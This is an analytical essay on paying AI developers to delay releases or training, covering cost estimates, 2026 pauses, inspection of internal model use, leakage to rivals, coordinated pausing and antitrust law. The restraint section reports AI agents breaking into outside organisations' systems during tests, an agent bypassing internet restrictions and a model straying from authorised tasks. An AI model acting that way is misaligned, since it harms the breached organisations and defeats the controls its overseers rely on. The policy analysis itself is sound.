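Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.65 billion a month. This is consistent with an earlier report, based on an unnamed source, of an annual rate above $65 billion at the end of July. OpenAI's revenue is less certain. In September, unnamed sources put its annual rate near $70 billion, but a newer Hindustan Times report, also based on unnamed sources, put it at $50 billion (about $4.2 billion a month) at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI declined to comment on the report, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

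Delaying one model would cost a company much less than this in sales, because it could keep selling its existing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of Anthropic's promises, says that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Customers kept buying during the delay, though revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on general sale.

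New models can also disappoint. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, largely because GPT-6.2 had a weak debut. A payer that compensated OpenAI for delaying GPT-6.2 might have paid for sales the model would never have made.

The company may worry more about losing its market position. Customers who move to a rival's better model may not come back, and investors may decide that the company has fallen behind for good. The table estimates how much Anthropic would lose by delaying one model for three months. The percentages are assumptions, chosen to show how much the price depends on what the payment covers.

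| What the payment covers | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All revenue | Sales stop completely | $17.0 billion |
| Extra sales from the new model | It would have raised sales by 20% | $3.4 billion |
| Extra sales, less the cost of providing them | Costs are half of sales | $1.7 billion |
| Extra sales and lost customers | Sales are also 10% lower for a year afterwards | $10.2 billion |
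| Loss to shareholders | A company worth $2 trillion loses 1% of its value | $20.0 billion |

The last row overlaps with the others because investors value the company for its future sales, but it shows that a small loss of confidence could cost shareholders more than a quarter's revenue. For OpenAI, a 1% fall in value would be $12.5 billion, equal to three months of revenue.

Anthropic's share price gives little basis for choosing between these estimates. The shares rose by about 7% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. But Tech Trenches notes that a major share index was adding Anthropic at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, so investors already knew about it.

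### Restraint without payment in 2026

A payer should also ask whether the developer would have waited anyway. In 2026 several developers did.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August. In September, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

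In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Payment would probably have added little to these first responses. Both companies had just learned that they could not fully control their models, and another break-in could have driven away customers and led to legal trouble. Paying for longer pauses might have done more. But OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 by the end of November, so even shelving a model gave the public only a short delay unless the newer one was safer.

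Some restraint came from government orders. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Paying the companies to wait would have added no further restraint while the orders were in force.

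Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because no accident came before it. The company delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei calls this a substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. No one paid the company to do this, although it may have benefited in other ways. Amodei says that a reputation for responsible behaviour helps it recruit, and that rivals then copy that behaviour.

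In February, however, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Payment could have covered its lost sales but could not have kept rivals from catching up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same reasoning in the company's prospectus, which treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do together.

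Anthropic's shareholders are probably not the main obstacle to a delay. The founders control most votes, and as a public benefit corporation the company must weigh the interests of people its work affects as well as profit. By Mowshowitz's count, it also had $131 billion available before its stock market listing, so it could afford a delay. Amodei opposes a complete pause on principle, considering it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

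Competition influenced what Anthropic released. On 19 September, a week after Amodei had called for a slowdown, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 three days later. Paying Anthropic to delay that model would very likely have changed what it did, but the company presumably thought the model was safe enough to sell.

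Developers tend to hold back the models they consider most dangerous to themselves even without payment, and they consider the models they are eager to sell to be safe. A payment is therefore most useful when a developer underestimates the danger or when most of the danger falls on other people. To recognise such a case, the payer needs its own evidence about the model.

### What an inspector would have to see

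Payers can easily check whether a developer has released a model. But a developer that delays a release can keep using the model internally, including to build its successor. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent almost three months inside the company and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with most of the speed-up probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. A developer paid only to delay release could continue this work and might have a much stronger model when the delay ended.

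Internal use is harder to inspect. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay mentions no outside check on the 14-day wait.

Poor detection would also raise the price. Suppose continuing to use a model internally is worth $3 billion to a developer, and the payer makes a single payment after inspection. A developer that cheats gains $3 billion but risks losing the payment. To deter cheating, the payment must be at least $6 billion if the inspector has an even chance of catching it, and at least $30 billion if the chance is one in ten.

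Pausing the training itself would close off more routes, but outsiders can measure the delay only if they know what the developer had planned. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its November training run, so outsiders cannot confirm how long it was delayed. The company also continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

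Another worry is that developers would train models in secret. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reproduces a debate about pausing that includes the argument that regulation would drive research into hidden computing centres with worse oversight. A commenter replies that nobody can hide a data centre that uses several gigawatts of power. That seems right for the largest training runs, but an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model, and would need access to computing records and staff. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies could provide this access, and a payer could make it a condition of payment.

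The payer also has to decide when the restraint ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a fixed end date is easy to verify but lets developers spend the waiting period preparing to race. A safety test measures the danger more directly, but companies will work hard to pass it whether or not their models are safe. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation decides what developers must show before they resume.

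### Rivals, China and open models

If the leading developer delays a model for three months and the next developer is two months behind, the public gains only two months, so leakage is a third. If the next developer is one month behind, leakage is two-thirds. Because American companies are so close behind one another, a payer would have to pay several of them, and the last to sign could demand far more than it would lose by waiting.

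Many people also expect Chinese developers to overtake American ones that slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that whether they would depends on how the Americans slow down. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind, but the article estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work in ways such as training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American companies have already tested.

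If American companies kept new models private for six more months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the American lead might stay much the same. Cutting American computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Leakage to China from a short release delay might be modest, but a longer pause would be riskier, and these estimates rest on limited evidence about how much Chinese developers gain by copying.

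Open-weight models are a different problem because anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. According to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026), Meta launched its first frontier model in October 2026 and three days later gave away another that can run on two desktop computers. A payer that had persuaded only OpenAI and Anthropic to wait would have had no agreement covering either model.

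In some ways, though, open-weight releases are well suited to payment. A breach would be obvious at once, and the harm would be permanent, so even a delay could be valuable. Patience says that Meta makes no money directly from the model it gave away, so the immediate loss from withholding it might be small. Meta could still ask for a large payment, since free models hold down the prices its rivals can charge. Developers in China and elsewhere could publish similar models, so the payment might buy very little time.

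### Coordinated pausing and competition law

Developers could agree to wait together without being paid. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design biological weapons. If a model has such capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers then pause work on similar models, restrict access to any they have released, and stop publishing related research. They resume only after investigating the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

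The two researchers describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, or each sign a contract with the same auditor, which would tell the others when one developer's model failed. Or the law could require them to pause. Whistleblowers, or a third party with the right to interview staff and read documents, could help detect cheating.

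Alaga and Schuett consider competition law a major obstacle. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause would keep products from customers. A safety motive may not make the pause legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A pause limited to models that had failed a specific test would be easier to defend than a general slowdown, but developers could not be sure of winning.

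Payment increases the antitrust risk if the money comes from a rival, because a court could see it as a payment to avoid competition, as in the drug cases. The risk would be lower if a government or charity made a separate offer to each developer. An offer valid only if everyone accepts would discourage hold-outs, but it would look more like an agreement among competitors, with the payer as go-between. The common auditor raises a similar concern, although it would reduce direct contact between rivals.

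Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting certain safety agreements or by ordering all AI developers to pause. European law also restricts agreements between competitors, so an American exemption would not protect the same companies in Europe.

### Payment, prohibition and liability

The strongest objection to paying developers is that they should not have a choice. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan has already failed if it depends on a company's consent. It adds that if OpenAI shut down, another developer would take its place. A ban would also cover the replacement, whereas a payer would have to find more money for each new developer.

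Requiring every developer to wait also removes much of the cost of waiting. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Each would still lose some time, but none would lose customers to a domestic rival that had moved ahead. In the earlier estimate, lost customers accounted for $6.8 billion of the $10.2 billion cost.

But passing such a law is difficult, and the details may favour the companies it is meant to restrain. Tech Trenches points out that a rich developer can afford testing and delays more easily than a small one. It also describes a leaked bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which would have let the government ask a court to stop a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act, a separate proposal, includes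 an emergency power to shut systems down. Mowshowitz worries in *AI #179 Part 2* that the act would permanently override state laws while leaving enforcement to a single federal official.

Making developers liable for the harm they cause would give them a reason to wait without anyone paying them. Liability would work best for accidents whose damages they can afford to pay. A company with assets of $200 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most a fifth of it, so it would still have too little reason to be careful. Common Dreams therefore argues for licensing and independent tests before release, as well as liability afterwards.

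Some people inside the companies support unpaid coordination. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Schuett said in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that he was not excited about purely voluntary pauses and that governments would probably need to enforce pauses at some point.

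The case for payment is strongest where these alternatives don't apply. A government can offer money to a foreign developer that its laws don't cover. Compensation could also change the decision of a small company with one product, which may not survive a delay that Anthropic could easily afford. Payment can also begin before a law passes, and could make the law easier to accept by covering computing bills and staff losses for a limited time, much as a fund could help factories destroy HFC-23 before the law required it.

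Even then, the payer would have to avoid rewarding companies for creating danger, which the HFC-23 credits failed to do. If only models that failed safety tests qualified for payment, a struggling company might train one to get the money. The payer could remove that incentive by paying for a fixed waiting period after every new model, whatever its test results, and limiting the number of models it paid for.
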